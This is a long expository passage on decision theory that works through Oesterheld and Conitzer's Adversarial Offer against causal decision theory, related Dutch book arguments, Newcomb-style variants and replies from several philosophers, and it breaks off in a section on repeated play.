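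He also stressed how little the proof assumes. The money is in box 1 only, in box 2 only, or in both, and for any probabilities over those three states at least one purchase has a positive C. A defender of CDT can't avoid the conclusion that CDT recommends buying by adding requirements, such as that the buyer's credences match the observed frequencies, because whatever follows from the basic assumptions still follows when we add others. The extra requirements could only show that no buyer can satisfy them all in this situation.

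### The gap on each sale

Suppose the buyer is equally likely to purchase either box and never declines. Suppose also that when the seller is wrong, she names the other box. Each box then holds $3 half the time, so C is $0.50 for both boxes. When the buyer purchases box 2, box 1 holds money 75% of the time, and buying it would have paid $1.25 on average. When the buyer purchases box 1, it gets −$0.25 on average. The formula for the gap gives

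C − V = 0.5 × (1.25 + 0.25) = $0.75

This matches the direct subtraction, 0.50 − (−0.25). The gap is the same for both boxes, so the average gap is also $0.75.

If somebody opens both boxes after every sale, the purchased boxes contain 75 cents on average and the others $2.25. The average across all boxes is $1.50, as the buyer's causal expected utilities imply, but the buyer tends to choose the box with less money.

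The gap between the expected utility CDT assigns to buying a box and what buying one yields depends on what the seller predicts when she is wrong. If she sometimes wrongly predicts no purchase, she fills both boxes in those cases, which raises the expected utility without changing what a purchase yields.

| When wrong, the seller predicts | C of each box | V of each box | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other box | $0.50 | −$0.25 | $0.75 |
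| The other box or no purchase, equally often | $0.69 | −$0.25 | $0.94 |
| No purchase | $0.88 | −$0.25 | $1.13 |

Once the buyer has paid for a box, it knows which one it chose, so it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty and worth less than the dollar it cost.

### How well the seller must predict

The seller needs less than 75% accuracy. A CDT agent will buy one of the two boxes, so the seller could guess which one correctly half the time. Suppose she is right with probability 1/2 + e, and let x be the prize she puts in a box instead of $3.

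For CDT to recommend buying whatever the buyer's credences, a box that holds money half the time has to be worth more than its price:

x/2 − 1 > 0, so x > 2

For the seller to profit, the box that the buyer purchases has to contain less than $1 on average:

(1/2 − e) × x < 1, so x < 2/(1 − 2e)

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that any prize between these limits works. With an accuracy of 75%, e is 0.25 and the prize can be between $2 and $4. At 51%, the upper limit falls to about $2.04. The seller makes the most when the prize is barely above $2, which gives her an average profit per sale of almost 2e dollars, or 50 cents at 75% accuracy and 2 cents at 51%. Any accuracy above chance is therefore enough for the seller to profit, and a buyer who follows CDT is safe only if its choices are completely unpredictable.

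Few people are that unpredictable, even when they try to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against humans by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

Another reader turned this game into an everyday version of the offer. An opponent will pay you $6 if you win and take $5 if you lose, and you may refuse to play. You know from experience that you win 30% of the time and lose 40%, so you lose 20 cents per game on average. But whichever throw the opponent makes, one of your three throws would win $6, one would lose $5 and one would tie. The causal expected utilities of the three throws therefore always add up to $1, so at least one is 33 cents or more, and CDT recommends playing.

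The seller can predict the buyer even more easily if the buyer is a deterministic program and she has its source code, because she can run a copy and see which box it buys. Anyone who defends CDT by saying that its followers are always unpredictable must then say that no such program can follow CDT, a position Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

One participant in the online discussion suspected that the case was contradictory, because the buyer knows how accurate the seller is. Oesterheld replied by describing a procedure that both sides can know about. The seller runs a copy of the buyer's program and then tosses two coins. She predicts the copy's choice unless both land tails, in which case she tosses again to pick one of the other two options. This makes her right exactly 75% of the time. A contradiction would arise if the buyer could work out everything that follows from its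 own source code, since it would know which box the seller had probably predicted and would buy the other one. Oesterheld concludes that nothing can reason that perfectly about itself, and CDT doesn't require such reasoning.

### When the money is in the predicted box

If the seller reverses her rule, the expected utility that CDT assigns to buying a box is lower than what buying yields, instead of higher. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't discuss this variation. Suppose she puts $3 in the box she predicts the buyer will purchase, leaves both boxes empty if she predicts no purchase, and charges $1.80 per box. She is still right 75% of the time, and when she is wrong, she has still predicted that the buyer would choose the other box.

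At even odds between the boxes, each holds money half the time:

C = 0.5 × 3 − 1.80 = −$0.30

V = 0.75 × 3 − 1.80 = +$0.45

The gap is now −$0.75. EDT recommends buying, which earns 45 cents on average, while CDT recommends keeping the money. The two theories disagree in this way at any price between $1.50 and $2.25.

In the original case, CDT recommends buying a box regardless of the buyer's credences, but here its advice depends on them. A buyer that is more than 70% sure it will buy box 1, and gives the remaining probability to box 2, assigns box 1 a positive C and buys it. A buyer that leans towards declining becomes more confident that both boxes are empty, so it declines. Declining and buying either box are all ratifiable, and a follower of CDT can miss the 45 cents because of the credences it started with.

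In this version the buyer loses nothing it already had, and the seller would have no reason to make the offer. The original is therefore a more serious objection to CDT, although the gap between the expected utility of buying and what buying yields is equally large in both.

### Buying at the toss of a coin

A reader who teaches game theory told Oesterheld that he would toss a fair coin to choose a box. If the seller can't foresee the toss, she predicts his choice correctly only half the time. The buyer then makes 50 cents on average, exactly the expected gain calculated using CDT.

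Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that ordinary CDT never requires the toss, for the same reason that it never favours the merchant's coin in Damascus. If the two boxes have equal C figures, CDT permits tossing, but it also permits always taking the box that comes first alphabetically, and the seller can exploit a buyer who does that. If box 1 always contains an extra cent, the buyer may not even be indifferent between the boxes.

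The toss also has to be independent of the prediction. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a predictor that simulates the buyer and puts $3 in the box that the simulated buyer did not take. If the simulated buyer takes neither box, the predictor puts $3 in one of them at random. A program that draws its "random" numbers from a stored list will draw the same numbers in the simulation, so any box it buys for $1 is empty. Its best policy is therefore to buy nothing.

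The buyer in that example might wonder whether it is the simulation. If so, its choice would affect what the predictor puts in the boxes, which a causal decision theorist can take into account. But a buyer that expects to decline still sees something to gain from buying. If it is the real buyer, the box that the simulated buyer is less likely to take is worth at least 50 cents more than its price. If it is the simulated buyer, it believes that its choice won't affect the winnings, because it expects the real buyer to decline.

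Even with an independent coin, CDT doesn't earn as much as possible from the original offer. Suppose the seller runs one perfect simulation and the simulated buyer makes its own separate random draw. If the buyer takes each box with probability q and otherwise declines, a purchased box is empty only when the simulated buyer took the same one. The buyer's average profit is

2q × (3(1 − q) − 1) = 2q × (2 − 3q)

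The buyer's expected profit is largest, at about 67 cents, when q is one third. The buyer then declines a third of the time, which sometimes leads the seller to fill both boxes. But when it is time to decline, each box holds money with probability 2/3 and buying either one has a C of $1, so CDT recommends buying. A follower of CDT therefore ends up with q at one half and an expected profit of 50 cents.

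*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) uses a related offer to test how agents learn. It concedes that artificial agents can almost always randomise independently in practice, but still counts relying on this as a defect, because a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems agents will face.

### A seller who punishes tossing

The seller can penalise randomising by leaving both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will do it. She may well be able to predict that the buyer will flip a coin, even though she can't predict how it will land.

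Oesterheld and Conitzer note a weakness in this scheme. The buyer may suspect that she predicted a toss and left both boxes empty, in which case CDT can recommend declining. If s is the buyer's credence that she predicted a toss, the probabilities of finding money in the two boxes add up to at least 1 − s. The better box is then worth at least

1.5 × (1 − s) − 1

which is positive only while s is below one third. The seller could raise the prize to make up for the buyer's suspicion. If s is one half, a prize just over $4 is enough to make CDT recommend buying, but she then has to be right more than 75% of the time to profit.

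A simpler method is for the seller to watch the buyer and empty the boxes if it tosses a coin. The toss now causes the loss, so CDT counts the loss against tossing. Paying $1 for a box chosen by a toss has a C of about −$1, so no follower of CDT will do it. That leaves the buyer with its original three options, and CDT recommends buying a box without tossing. The seller can see a coin toss without special powers, but she would need something like a brain scan to detect a person choosing at random in his head.

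Some readers thought it unfair to punish an agent for randomising. One compared it to punishing an agent for following a particular decision theory, which would prove nothing about that theory because an agent could be punished for following any theory. He would let a predictor foresee only what the agent does, or sample a few times from the choices the agent might make. Oesterheld replied that an agent's probabilities of buying each box are part of its behaviour, unlike the theory it used to arrive at them. But he conceded that the punishment argument fails under the reader's restriction. If payoffs depend only on the agent's action and a finite number of samples, the average payoff changes smoothly as the agent changes its probabilities, and the agent always has at least one ratifiable way to randomise.

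This concession matters for ratificationism, the view that a rational agent chooses only ratifiable options. Without a coin, no option in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable. A buyer sure of purchasing one box prefers the other, and a buyer sure of declining thinks both are probably full and so prefers to buy. If the buyer has an independent fair coin, tossing it is ratifiable, so ratificationism requires the toss, which ordinary CDT doesn't. But if the seller leaves the boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss, tossing isn't ratifiable either, because a buyer sure of tossing would rather keep its dollar. A ratificationist could insist that the decision to randomise should itself be unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that at this point one might as well deny that Newcomb-like problems are possible.

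### Whether a follower of CDT would make up its mind

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) suggests that people who follow CDT may randomise without deciding to. Neal, a statistician who defends CDT, examines a two-stage relative of Newcomb's problem in which deliberation is unstable in the same way. He imagines that the agent can press a button to switch its tentative choice, and that a timer it can't see eventually makes the current choice final. Each choice makes the alternative look better, so the agent keeps pressing the button, and its final choice depends on exactly when the timer stops. Neal argues that nobody could predict this choice without simulating the agent's thoughts in detail, and that a rule against randomising is therefore a rule against using CDT. He suggests that the same argument might show that the Adversarial Offer can't be realised, but doesn't work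 this out.

If we give the buyer such a button, the selection will switch back and forth between the boxes and end on each about half the time. A seller who can't foresee where it stops will predict no better than chance, and the buyer will make a profit. But this result depends heavily on the hidden timer, which is itself a randomising device. Without one, a person's habits may determine where he stops, as they might when the man in Damascus breaks a tie.

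Neal has a stronger point about what the buyer should believe. A seller could be right about 75% of her customers without being right about 75% of those who keep changing their minds. A buyer who notices himself vacillating might reasonably doubt that her overall record applies to him. Oesterheld and Conitzer rule this out by stipulating that the buyer believes the 75% figure applies to him, and Neal's argument makes that stipulation more questionable for a human buyer. His argument has little force for a deterministic program, because a copy of the program will change its mind at the same steps and stop at the same box.

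In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz also denies that CDT recommends buying, and treats the offer much as he treats Death and the coin. No option remains best once the buyer settles on it, so the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit and does better than followers of EDT.

Indecision isn't stable either if she can foresee it. Schwarz finds declining intuitively better and sees no appeal in the idea that buying is right. But he also takes seriously the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any option here.

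This answers the charge that CDT recommends that the buyer lose money, but it doesn't give a buyer who follows CDT a reason to decline. Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof applies to whatever credences the buyer has when choosing, and by those credences some purchase always has a higher C than declining.

### Whether the case is out of bounds

A defender of CDT might say that the theory was never meant for predictable agents, so this offer is not a fair test of it. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that many decision theorists will want to say this. The offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which defenders of CDT use to show the theory's advantages. And if CDT doesn't apply to predictable agents, we still need a theory that does, because some agents are computer programs, whose choices can be predicted.

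Another participant in the online discussion defended CDT by arguing that a rational buyer should find it far more likely that the seller cheats, by changing what is in the boxes after the purchase, than that she can read minds. If the purchase does affect the contents, C and V are both −$0.25 and CDT recommends declining. This is sensible advice for someone who meets such a seller in the street, but it no longer applies if the buyer can rule out cheating, for example because a third party films the boxes from the night before until they are opened. CDT then recommends buying again. The seller also doesn't need to read minds, since she only has to predict the buyer's choice slightly better than by guessing.

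### Buyers who don't settle on one probability

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a modification of CDT that avoids the loss and still recommends two-boxing. If the buyer has no good basis for assigning a single probability to box 1 being full, it can consider a set of probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. It then follows the maxmin rule, choosing the option whose lowest expected utility across these distributions is highest.

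Suppose the buyer thinks the probability of money in each box could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. The lowest causal expected utility of either box is

0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25

Declining is worth $0 on every distribution, so the buyer declines. In Newcomb's problem the same rule recommends two-boxing, because a dominant action always gets the higher rating. Under this rule, the buyer also has a reason to toss an independent coin if one is available. When the probabilities for the two boxes sum to at least one, a fair toss is worth at least 50 cents on every distribution, although neither box is worth buying directly.

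Buying box 1 and buying box 2 are roughly complementary bets, since one wins whenever the other loses. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept at least one of two such bets, and following that requirement costs the buyer money here. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Bradley, who argues that an agent with imprecise probabilities need not follow it.

With a $3 prize, the modification works only if the buyer's probability range for each box extends below one third. A buyer who puts both probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 will expect to gain at least 20 cents from either box, buy one and lose 25 cents on average. The rule doesn't set the width of the range, and a buyer who widens it to match the seller's record is using, through the range, the same evidence that EDT uses directly.

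A cautious buyer can also miss a profit when nobody is predicting its choice. Suppose a machine has put $3 in one of the two boxes by a process the buyer knows nothing about, and the buyer again allows any probability from 0.25 to 0.75. The buyer will refuse to pay $1 for either box unless it can toss a coin, even though its choice is no longer evidence about where the money is. If it assigned even odds instead, ordinary CDT and EDT would both recommend buying, and it would make 50 cents on average if the odds were in fact even.

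## Two valuations at two times, and the Dutch books they allow

A buyer that follows CDT expects to profit from the Adversarial Offer only while it is choosing a box. It expects to lose 25 cents on average both the day before and as soon as it has paid.

This happens because CDT treats the choice an agent is now making differently from the agent's past and future choices. While the buyer is choosing, it values each purchase at C(a), which it calculates without changing its beliefs about the prediction. On the previous day, the purchase is still an uncertain future event, so the buyer expects the average of V(a) over the actions it might take, as an outside observer would. After the purchase, it values the box it bought at V(a).

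| When | How the buyer values the offer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Σ_a P(a) × V(a) | −$0.25 |
| Tuesday, while choosing | The higher C(a) | $0.50 or more |
| Tuesday, after paying | V(a) for the box it bought | −$0.25 |

The boxes stay the same between Monday and Tuesday. Someone who knows how the buyer's valuation will change can trade with the buyer at both times. If the trades lose the buyer money whatever happens, they form a Dutch book.

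### Paying to avoid tomorrow's offer

If the seller were a perfect predictor, the Adversarial Offer would be a Dutch book, because every box she sold would be empty. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer look for a guaranteed loss that requires the seller to be only 75% accurate. A guaranteed loss makes a more convincing argument than an expected one, because defenders of CDT and EDT disagree about how to calculate expected loss.

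The simplest scheme would let the buyer return its box for a small fee. Once it has paid, it thinks the box is worth only 75 cents, so it would pay 10 cents to get its dollar back. But a buyer that foresees this will expect to lose 10 cents by buying, so it won't buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore put the extra trade before the sale.

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if it pays her 20 cents. She doesn't try to predict whether it will pay, and the buyer can't bind itself on Monday to a choice on Tuesday. It knows that it will buy a box if she offers one, so its causal expected utilities on Monday are

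C(pay) = −$0.20

C(refuse) = 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25

CDT recommends paying, as it would for any fee below 25 cents. The buyer loses 20 cents for certain, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing. The seller makes less on average when the buyer pays the fee, so if she expects it to buy a box on Tuesday, she will hope it refuses on Monday.

Paying on Monday isn't a mistake in itself, given what the buyer will do on Tuesday. A buyer that used EDT on Monday and knew it would use CDT on Tuesday would also pay. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the prospect of buying a box on Tuesday makes the Dutch book possible.

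The seller made the prediction herself, so one might object that this isn't a genuine Dutch book, in which the bookie knows nothing that the agent doesn't. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer the objection by having a third party make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them to the seller closed.

### Whether Monday and Tuesday should agree

A defender of CDT can ask why an agent's choices at different times must be consistent. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it now wants to bind itself to a later choice that it foresees it won't otherwise make. An agent that follows CDT is dynamically inconsistent in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor scans its brain, it would pay to bind itself to one-boxing, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill the big box. After the scan, if it is unbound, it takes both boxes. Most decision theorists don't count this inconsistency against CDT.

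Followers of EDT can't object, because they do something similar when both boxes are transparent. Before looking, they would pay to bind themselves to one-boxing, since this would be evidence that the big box is full. Once they have seen what is in it, they take both.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept these excuses because something happens between the two decisions. The scan ends the agent's causal influence over the big box, and looking inside ends the evidential connection. In the opt-out case, nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer's valuation changes only because the purchase has become its current choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that defenders of a dynamic inconsistency often argue that it doesn't lead to a Dutch book, but that this one does.

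They advise caution about judging a theory by cases with several decisions. But someone who sets all such cases aside still has to address the original offer, which involves only one decision.

### Choosing a whole policy

The sure loss would disappear if the buyer could commit to a policy on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a modification called policy-CDT, under which the buyer follows on Tuesday whatever policy it would have committed to on Monday. There are four policies: pay the fee, buy box 1, buy box 2, or refuse everything. In every state, refusing everything leaves the buyer 20 cents better off than paying the fee, so a buyer following policy-CDT never pays it.

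But policy-CDT doesn't recommend refusing everything either. The seller has already made her prediction by Monday, so at least one of the two policies of buying a box has a causal expected utility of 50 cents or more. An agent who follows policy-CDT therefore loses 25 cents on average instead of 20 cents for certain.

A formal version of the idea has the same result. Everitt and colleagues calculate an action's causal value by supposing that something outside the agent sets the action. They also consider setting the agent's whole future policy this way, and prove that the resulting theory always agrees with the original, because an intervention on a future action provides no evidence. In their version, Monday's buyer would also treat Tuesday's purchase as an intervention and value it at 50 cents or more. The valuations on the two days would then agree, but both would overestimate what buying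 a box yields.

It is also unclear when the policy should start. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans it on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If policy-CDT means following the policy that the agent would have chosen before its first decision, the agent should one-box, because a commitment made on Thursday would have influenced the scan. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would come after the scan, and it should two-box. Few causal decision theorists will want the peppermint decision to change what the agent should do in Newcomb's problem.

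Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine that the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision. The couple share a bank account, have the same beliefs and both follow CDT, so she pays the 20 cents. Each spouse makes only one decision, and Oesterheld and Conitzer don't know what policy-CDT should recommend to either.

### An undecided buyer, and a swap for $60

Schwarz thinks Tuesday's buyer should stay undecided instead of buying a box, so he sees no reason for it to pay 20 cents on Monday. He makes one exception. If rationality neither permits nor forbids any option on Tuesday, and the buyer expects to buy a box anyway, he thinks it should pay the fee. This doesn't trouble him much, because the buyer is protecting itself against its own foreseeable foolishness, much as someone might hand over his car keys before a party. However, this defence works only if buying a box would be foolish, and the form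 of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer criticise recommends buying one.

Schwarz finds a two-stage case from Gallow more puzzling. An agent takes one of three boxes and can then pay $60 to swap box A for B, B for C, or C for A. A predictor has foreseen both choices and filled the boxes according to which box the agent will end up with.

| Predicted final box | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
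| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

Suppose the agent has taken box A and the predictor is perfect. If the predictor foresaw that the agent would keep A, box B holds $100 and A holds nothing. If the predictor foresaw a swap, B holds nothing and A holds a $100 debt. B is better by $100 in both states, so swapping gains $40 after the $60 fee. CDT recommends the swap whichever box the agent took first. An agent that follows CDT ends up with an empty box and loses $60, while one that follows EDT keeps its first box and breaks even.

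Staying undecided doesn't help with the second choice, because swapping is better in every state the agent thinks possible. Gallow compares the agent's earlier and later selves to members of a group who each choose sensibly but together end up worse off. Schwarz replies that this can't happen to selves that care only about the same total. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor puts a debt in the box a follower of CDT will take first and nothing in the one a follower of EDT will take. But he concedes that followers of CDT don't strictly have worse options at the first stage, since the contents of the three boxes always add up to zero.

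### A side bet on surviving

In the opt-out case, the buyer pays because of what it will do later. Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* uses the change that comes immediately after a choice. He adds two bets to Death in Damascus, where a CDT agent evenly split between the cities gives itself a 50% chance of surviving in either.

When the man chooses a city, he can also pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if he survives. The bet's causal expected utility is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he takes it. Right after he acts, before he learns anything else, the bookie offers him 0.5 for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. He now knows which city he chose and is sure that Death will find him there, so he accepts.

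| | The man dies | The man survives |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | −1 | +2 |
| Second bet | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When he is choosing a city, he foresees that he will later accept the second bet, and he considers it a bad deal. But refusing the first bet wouldn't prevent this, because the bookie will offer the second either way, so the first still looks like an improvement of 0.5. This is how Demski avoids the problem with the returnable box.

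Death's predictions don't have to be perfect. If Death is right with probability r, the man accepts the second bet when 0.5 is more than 3(1 − r), that is, when r is above about 83%. But Death must be able to foresee which city the man will pick when he is evenly split. Otherwise, the man still thinks he has an even chance after choosing, and he refuses to sell.

Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* contains a similar pair of offers. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if a predictor expected the agent to press it, and pays $1 if the predictor didn't. The agent can then bet that the predictor was right, winning 50 cents if so and losing $1.50 if not. An agent that presses and bets loses 50 cents either way. Pressing has the higher causal expected utility if the agent expects to take the bet and is more than 50% confident that the predictor expected it to press.

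Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, answers that the agent shouldn't stop deliberating with those credences. Deliberation can stably end in three states: sure of pressing, which is worth −50 cents; sure of not pressing, worth +50 cents; and evenly split, worth nothing. On the version of CDT he favours, the agent should settle on the best of these, so it doesn't press, takes the bet and gains 50 cents. A version that allows the agent to settle on any of the three may permit the sure loss. Schwarz takes this as a reason to prefer his version.

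### A contract on a single action

Demski published a more general argument in 2020. It applies to any decision in which some action a has different values of C(a) and V(a), and to any theory that evaluates actions by counterfactuals, whether or not these are causal. Suppose C(a) is higher, and let U be what the agent gets from the original decision. The argument has five steps:

1. Just before choosing, the agent gives a probability above zero to taking a.
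2. A bookie offers it a contract for a price of 2d. If the agent takes a, he will pay it C(a) − U, or collect the difference if U is larger. If the agent does anything else, the contract is void.
3. The agent isn't yet choosing whether to take a, so it uses its ordinary credences and values the contract at P(a) × (C(a) − V(a)). This is above zero, so if d is small enough, the agent buys.
4. While the agent is choosing, the bookie offers to buy the contract back for d. If it considers taking a, it now expects U to be C(a), so the contract is worth nothing. If it considers another action, the contract is void. CDT recommends selling in both cases.
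5. The agent has paid 2d and received d, so it has lost d whatever it does.

If V(a) is higher than C(a), the bookie reverses the payments.

Suppose a buyer is evenly split between the boxes in the Adversarial Offer. For each box, C is $0.50 and V is −$0.25. The contract on box 1 pays the buyer $1.50 if it buys that box and finds it empty, and costs it $1.50 if it finds the $3. Beforehand, the contract is worth 0.5 × $0.75, or about 38 cents, so the buyer will pay 20 cents for it. While choosing, it thinks box 1 is as likely to be full as empty, so it values the contract at zero and sells it back for 10 cents.

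This argument also applies to Newcomb's problem. The errors for the two actions cancel on average there, but a contract can cover just one action. With Demski's dollar amounts and a probability p of one-boxing, a contract on either action is worth 10p(1 − p) dollars beforehand. This is $2.50 when the agent is evenly split and about 10 cents when it is 99% sure that it will two-box. Demski accepts that the possible loss shrinks with the probability of the action. He thinks agents with limited computing power will lose a little to Dutch books anyway, and need only avoid losing too much.

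He concludes that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree for any action that has a non-negligible probability. He wants to keep counterfactuals and constrain them, and doesn't conclude that agents should use EDT. One reason is that he thinks an agent that relies directly on conditional expectations goes wrong in another problem, Troll Bridge.

The argument as stated has the same weakness as the returnable box. An agent that looks ahead can see that it will sell the contract for half what it paid, so it shouldn't buy. To fix this, the second offer has to be unconditional, as it was in Damascus. While the agent is choosing, the bookie can offer it d in return for a promise to pay him whatever the contract would pay, whether or not the agent owns the contract. CDT recommends accepting in either case. Since the agent can foresee that it will make this promise, owning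 the contract beforehand is worth more to it than the price, so it buys the contract and loses d.

Demski also assumes that buying the contract doesn't change how likely the agent is to take each action. He points out that ordinary Dutch book arguments make the same kind of assumption. He rejects the charge that the bookie exploits private knowledge, because the bookie needs only C(a), V(a) and P(a), all of which the agent knows.

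### Cosmic rays and very small bets

A reader of *Dutch-Booking CDT* objected that a bet can change which action is best. Suppose an agent can take a left path, worth 0, or a right path, worth −10. Being hit by a cosmic ray lowers its payoff by 1,000. The agent would never go right on purpose, so if it does, a ray has almost certainly scrambled its decision. C(right) is therefore about −10 and V(right) about −1,010.

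The bookie might offer a bet that costs 1 and returns 12 if the agent goes right without being hit. But going right with the bet has a causal expected utility of about −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, which is better than going left. The agent now goes right on purpose, so doing so is no longer evidence of a ray. It expects to win the bet and won't sell it back cheaply. The reader concluded that Demski had a Dutch book for Death in Damascus, but not for every case in which C and V differ.

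Demski answered by making the bets too small to affect which path is best. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a ray hits the agent and sends it right, and that otherwise the agent goes right one time in a billion. Before choosing, it can pay one millionth of a unit for a bet that returns 2 units if it goes right and a ray has hit it. The expected return is about two millionths, so it accepts. While choosing, it can collect 0.1 millionths by promising to pay 2 units in the same circumstances. If it goes left, it will never have to pay, so CDT recommends going left and making the promise. The payouts of the two bets cancel, so the agent loses 0.9 millionths overall.

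These numbers don't quite guarantee a loss. When a CDT agent considers going right, it still puts the chance of a ray at one in a million. The promise then has an expected cost of two millionths, twenty times what the agent would collect, so under CDT it should keep the first bet. Demski's 2020 contract fixes this by making the agent pay a small sum if it goes right unharmed, which brings the contract's causal expected utility to exactly zero. The bookie can also scale the contract down until it doesn't affect which path the agent chooses.

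An agent that goes right only by accident isn't certain to lose. It chooses to go left and sell the contract. If a ray then sends it right and also prevents the sale, it still has a contract that pays well. Demski concedes that such an agent may escape the Dutch book, but says that a theory of rational choice should give good advice to every agent, including one that sometimes acts by accident, and CDT advises this one to accept a Dutch book. He notes that defenders of CDT rely on the same standard when they use the smoking lesion against EDT, since it is hard to see how a follower of EDT could ever be in that situation.

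### Agents that know what they will do, or never settle it

A follower of CDT might claim to know its own choice, because it can work out which action has the highest C. If it is certain that it will take a, C(a) and V(a) are equal, and a contract on any other action is worthless because that action has a probability of zero. This protects a two-boxer who is certain of two-boxing, but not the man in Damascus, because CDT recommends staying as soon as he is certain that he will go to Aleppo.

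Another of Demski's readers tentatively suggested a third possibility besides a Dutch book and the agreement of C with V, which is that an agent like this may never finish deliberating. When it is about to act, it treats that fact as evidence. If the action still looks best, the agent goes ahead. If not, it reconsiders until it is about to do something else, and then repeats the process. Nobody can complete a trade with an agent that never chooses. But in Damascus, failing to choose has the same result as choosing to stay, because a man who is still deliberating tomorrow will be there when Death looks for him.

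Deliberation could also remove the opportunity to trade if, before the agent acted, it supplied all the evidence that the action would provide. C and V would then agree at the moment of choice. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) examines a model of this kind, which Huttegger built on Skyrms's account of deliberation. It argues that the model can't reconcile EDT with CDT without questionable extra assumptions, and that the assumptions needed for Death in Damascus are more questionable than those needed for Newcomb's problem.

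### How much a sure loss proves

Some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch book arguments. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd for a defender of CDT to accept those and ignore the ones against CDT.

However, not every Dutch book argument succeeds. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes that an agent is incoherent only if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses money under every interpretation of the claims in them. She argues that by this test, Dutch books support the axioms of probability but not Reflection, a principle that links an agent's present credences to its future ones. Demski's two side bets lose 0.5 whatever "the man survives" means. It is less clear that bets accepted at different times, on different valuations, should count as one set.

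Ahmed argues that anyone who rejects an act because another would certainly have been better should reject a sequence of acts for the same reason. In his example, the small box is empty, and the big box holds $100 if a reliable predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that the predictor was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

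| What the agent does | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes, bets she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-boxes, bets she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-boxes, bets she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-boxes, bets she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Whichever way the agent chose, it is confident that the predictor was right and bets on that. But one-boxing followed by that bet always pays $50 less than two-boxing followed by the opposite bet. Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that an agent controls only the choice it is now making. He thinks an agent's present and future selves are in the same position as two prisoners who both confess. The prisoners would have done better if both had stayed silent, but neither could have brought that about alone.

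The example partly supports him, because it shows that a sequence of choices can be the most profitable to follow even though another is better in every state. One-boxing and then betting that the predictor was right yields about $125, more than any other sequence, and EDT also recommends it. But this can't justify paying 20 cents on Monday. Paying costs 20 cents in every state and refusing both offers costs nothing, so no correlation between the buyer's choices and the prediction could make paying more profitable.

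There are also Dutch books against EDT. Several involve Sleeping Beauty, who is woken one or more times depending on a coin toss and forgets each waking. "Halfers" think that when she wakes, her credence in heads should still be one half, and "thirders" think it should be one third. Briggs showed that a bookie can exploit thirders who follow EDT, and argued that halfers who follow EDT are safe. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) describes a variant in which those halfers can be exploited too.

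CDT does no better here. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) presents a Dutch book against thirders who follow CDT. Hitchcock had already presented one against halfers who follow CDT, so the paper concludes that CDT fails with either credence. The paper suggests that CDT goes wrong by letting outcomes the agent knows are impossible influence the decision. One example is the 3 units that the man in Damascus hopes to win by surviving, if Death predicts perfectly.

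Demski argues that EDT is nevertheless consistent over time when payoffs depend only on what the agent actually does, and not on what it would have done in situations that never arose. A later choice then adds to the agent's earlier expected utility what it will be worth when the agent makes it, multiplied by the probability of reaching that choice, so the agent has no reason to want its later self to choose differently. Newcomb's original problem and the opt-out case meet this condition, but the version with transparent boxes doesn't, because what the agent sees depends on a prediction of how it would respond.

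## Repeated play and learning from the payoffs of actions not taken

A bookie can exploit the gap between C and V with only one or two trades. An agent that plays the same game many times might notice that it keeps getting less than it expected. Whether this experience closes the gap depends on what the agent records and how it averages the record.

### A hundred days with a perfect seller

Suppose the seller from the Adversarial Offer comes back every day for 100 days and now predicts perfectly. Each box still costs $1, and she puts $3 in every box she expects the buyer not to take. Each evening someone opens both boxes and tells the buyer what was in them.

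Each morning the buyer works out what each box would have paid on average so far, then buys the one with the higher average, or box 1 if they are tied. On day 1 it buys box 1, which is empty, and learns that box 2 held $3. On day 2 it therefore buys box 2, which is empty, and learns that box 1 held $3. The averages are now equal, so on day 3 it buys box 1 again, and it keeps alternating until the end.

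| | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which the buyer took it | 50 | 50 |
| Average contents over all 100 days | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Average profit according to the queries | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Average profit on the days the buyer took it | −$1 | −$1 |

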